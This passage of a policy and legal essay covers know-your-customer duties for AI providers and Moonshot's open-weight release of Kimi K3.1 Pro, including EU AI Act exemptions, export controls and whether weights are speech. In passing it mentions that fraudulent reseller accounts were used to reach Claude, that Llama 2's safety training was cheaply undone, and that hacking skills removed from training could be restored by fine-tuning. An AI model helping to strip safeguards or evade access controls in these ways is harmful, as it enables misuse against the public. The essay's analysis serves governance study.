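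A product built on the model puts another company between the provider and the user, as in the waterworks example. The provider can contractually require that company to identify its users and exclude certain people, but will rarely find out whether it does.

An authorised reseller can make similar promises, but an unauthorised one makes none. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories reached Claude through unauthorised commercial services, one of which managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The provider's records can then be worse than none, because the names in them do not belong to the users, and a court that orders the provider to identify an account holder could receive a complete, properly preserved file on the wrong person.

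### What banks have to do

Banks have faced this problem for much longer, and American law sets rules for how they deal with it.

| | A bank | An AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| New customers | Must collect a person's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and verify the person's identity | No general duty |
| Owners of a company | Must identify people who own 25% or more, and one person who controls it | No general duty |
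| People under sanctions | May not serve them | May not serve them |
| Suspicious activity | Must report it to the Treasury, usually within 30 days, without telling the customer | No general duty |
| Customers with customers of their own | Must examine the foreign banks that hold accounts with it, and may not serve banks that exist only on paper | No general duty |

No American or EU law is publicly known to impose a general know-your-customer duty on AI providers in 2026. The nearest American attempt, a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, would have made cloud companies verify foreign customers and report some who trained large models on their computers. The department does not appear to have finalized the rule, which covered renting computing power, not using somebody else's model. Sanctions law applies to AI providers as to any American company, but it lets them decide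 how to identify their customers. The June export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came close to requiring identity checks, because it depended on users' nationality.

China's 2023 rules on synthetic content require services that generate text or images to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card, before letting them publish. Moonshot therefore faces a kind of identity rule at home that its American rivals do not.

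A duty modelled on banking would probably help most with resellers. If providers had to examine every customer who resells access, as banks examine foreign banks, they could not excuse themselves by saying they never dealt with the final user. Banks also have legal protection when they report in good faith, which providers would need in cases like Tumbler Ridge.

But banks' record suggests that identity checks may achieve less than hoped. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion for failing to stop money laundering, even though the rules for banks are far stricter than any proposed for AI. Identity checks would also put off people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone asking about an abusive partner, and would shut out people without the right documents. It would make more sense to require checks for unusually dangerous abilities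 and very large volumes of use than for every chat account.

### When the weights become public

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that anyone can now deploy the model independently. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it a capability score of 55 in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53.

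For 12 days, Moonshot had the same powers over the model that Anthropic has over Claude. It still has those powers on its own service, but not over copies on other people's computers. Forkast, writing about K3, adds that people can run such copies on machines with no network connection, where nobody outside can monitor them.

A licence still applies after a developer publishes a model's weights. Moonshot's 2025 licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, let almost anyone use the model for almost any purpose. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes the licence's one unusual condition, that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". A developer could add a ban on hacking to such a licence and sue a company that broke the ban, though courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights.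 A licence is much more useful against a large business with a public product than against a criminal running the model in secret.

Hosting companies also remain a point of control, because few people can run a model this large themselves. Willison puts K3's weights at 1.56 terabytes. A common type of AI processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 20 of them just to hold the weights. Most users will therefore rent access from a company that has the hardware, and that company can check identities, run classifiers and close accounts. A government can give orders to the hosts in its territory. But each host sees only its own customers, no single company can withdraw the model for everyone, and a user banned by one host can go to another that offers the same model.

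### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can also leave a dangerous skill out of a model, and that protection goes wherever the weights go. Moonshot says it removed material related to cyberattacks from training because it was going to publish the model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

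| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version without cuts had gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain, so the model Moonshot published is still much better at hacking than the one it replaced.

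Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* may help explain why the effect was so small. It describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on tasks and feedback. If Moonshot removed material only from that stage, K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had learned. General programming skill also carries over to hacking, and a developer can't remove it without ruining the product. Someone with the weights and enough hardware could train the model further on hacking exercises and recover some of what Moonshot had left out.

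The cuts were still worth making. They made some extra work for attackers, and Moonshot kept its release below the level that DeepSeek's open model had already reached on the same test. But they also made the model less useful to defenders, who need the same skill to find and repair flaws.

### The EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act partially exempts developers of open models. A provider of a general-purpose model normally has to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. It does not have to do either if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A non-European provider that meets these conditions also does not have to appoint a representative in the EU. Every provider must still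 have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

A developer can lose the exemption through its licence. The Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that limit a model to research or non-commercial use, or that restrict its use once a product has a certain number of users. Charging for access to the model also ends the exemption. The K2 licence has a threshold of 100 million users, but products above it only have to give credit, which the guidelines allow licences to require.

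For a model like K3.1 Pro, the licence probably doesn't matter, because the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The act presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training operations is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (individual weights) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If it uses 3% of them for each token, about the same share as K2, N is 84 billion, and training passes the threshold at about 20 trillion tokens. That is a plausible amount for a frontier model, and Moonshot then did further training to produce K3.1 Pro.

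If the presumption applies, Moonshot has the same duties on the EU market as Anthropic but fewer ways to carry them out, because it can't see how people use downloaded copies of its model. It can learn of an incident involving those copies only if someone reports it. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but that order would affect Moonshot's own service and not the downloaded copies.

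The act also does little about people who alter the model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The researchers who undid Llama 2's safety training for under $200 used far less. Someone who strips the safeguards from K3.1 Pro would probably not take on a provider's duties under the AI Act, though they may break other laws by what they do next.

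### Can export law reach published weights?

American export rules exclude published information and software. This exclusion fits downloadable weights well, although it is a poor fit for Fable 5. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most capable closed models but not published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The exclusion has a practical reason as well as a principled one, since requiring a licence to send a file to China achieves nothing when anyone there can download it.

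Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious ones come before a model's weights are published. The United States can restrict the chips a developer needs for training. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia servers, possibly through Thailand. The United States could also require an American developer to get a licence before publishing the weights of a very dangerous model.

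Neither measure would stop an American company from using K3.1 Pro. Putting Moonshot on the US Commerce Department's list of restricted companies would mainly limit what Americans send to Moonshot, not what they download from it. To keep the model out, the government would need something closer to an import ban, and the department has powers over technology from foreign adversaries. According to China's Commerce Ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups have urged the US government not to cut off Chinese open models.

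### Are weights speech?

A law that banned publishing weights, or required a licence to publish them, would also face a First Amendment challenge. In the 1990s the US government required licences to export encryption software, and a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, sued for the right to publish his source code. A federal appeals court panel ruled for him in 1999, though the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

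Weights are a harder case because no person writes them, and nobody can read an argument in a list of 2.8 trillion numbers. The government would say that publishing them is more like distributing a machine than a book. Opponents can reply that researchers study weights and build on one another's, much as programmers do with code. Even if weights are speech, the government could regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function.

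The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot probably could not bring the case itself. An American who wanted to download the model might be able to. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The court held that the law burdened their right to receive it.

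In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks a licensing system should have First Amendment protections anyway. That seems wise, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that a film was unprotected. An unpublished procedure like the one for reviewing closed models would have little chance of meeting that standard.

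### The case for openness

A researcher who has the weights can test a model without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot stop the tests by closing an account. Published weights would have given access to the security experts whom Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing. They also give researchers the white-box access that the European Commission needs legal powers to demand from a closed provider. Anthropic alleged in February that DeepSeek had used Claude to prepare answers that steer users away from politically sensitive subjects. Anyone can test an open model for that kind of bias. They still cannot see the training data, so they may not be able to tell from the weights alone whether the developer distilled someone else's model.

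Published weights stay the same, which helps lawyers when a dispute depends on what a model would have answered. An expert can load the weights a year later and run the same prompt many times, as long as the parties know which version and settings the user had. A provider may have changed or retired a hosted model by then. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines also keeps its clients' information away from any provider, with no 30-day retention or outside reviewer. The firm still has the same duty to preserve logs, and the same rules on privilege apply.

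The other main benefit is independence. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on 12 June, a company with its own copy of an open model could keep working. No provider could suspend the company, raise the price it paid or shut it out because its owners had changed. But the company has to pay for the 20 or more processors, keep the system secure and do its own checks for misuse. If it rents the hardware instead, it depends on a host, though it can move the same model to another host.

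Any regulator can download K3.1 Pro and examine it as closely as its staff and computers allow, without Moonshot's cooperation. However, regulators cannot find out how many people are running the model, who they are or what they have asked it to do, and Moonshot could not provide that information even under a court order.
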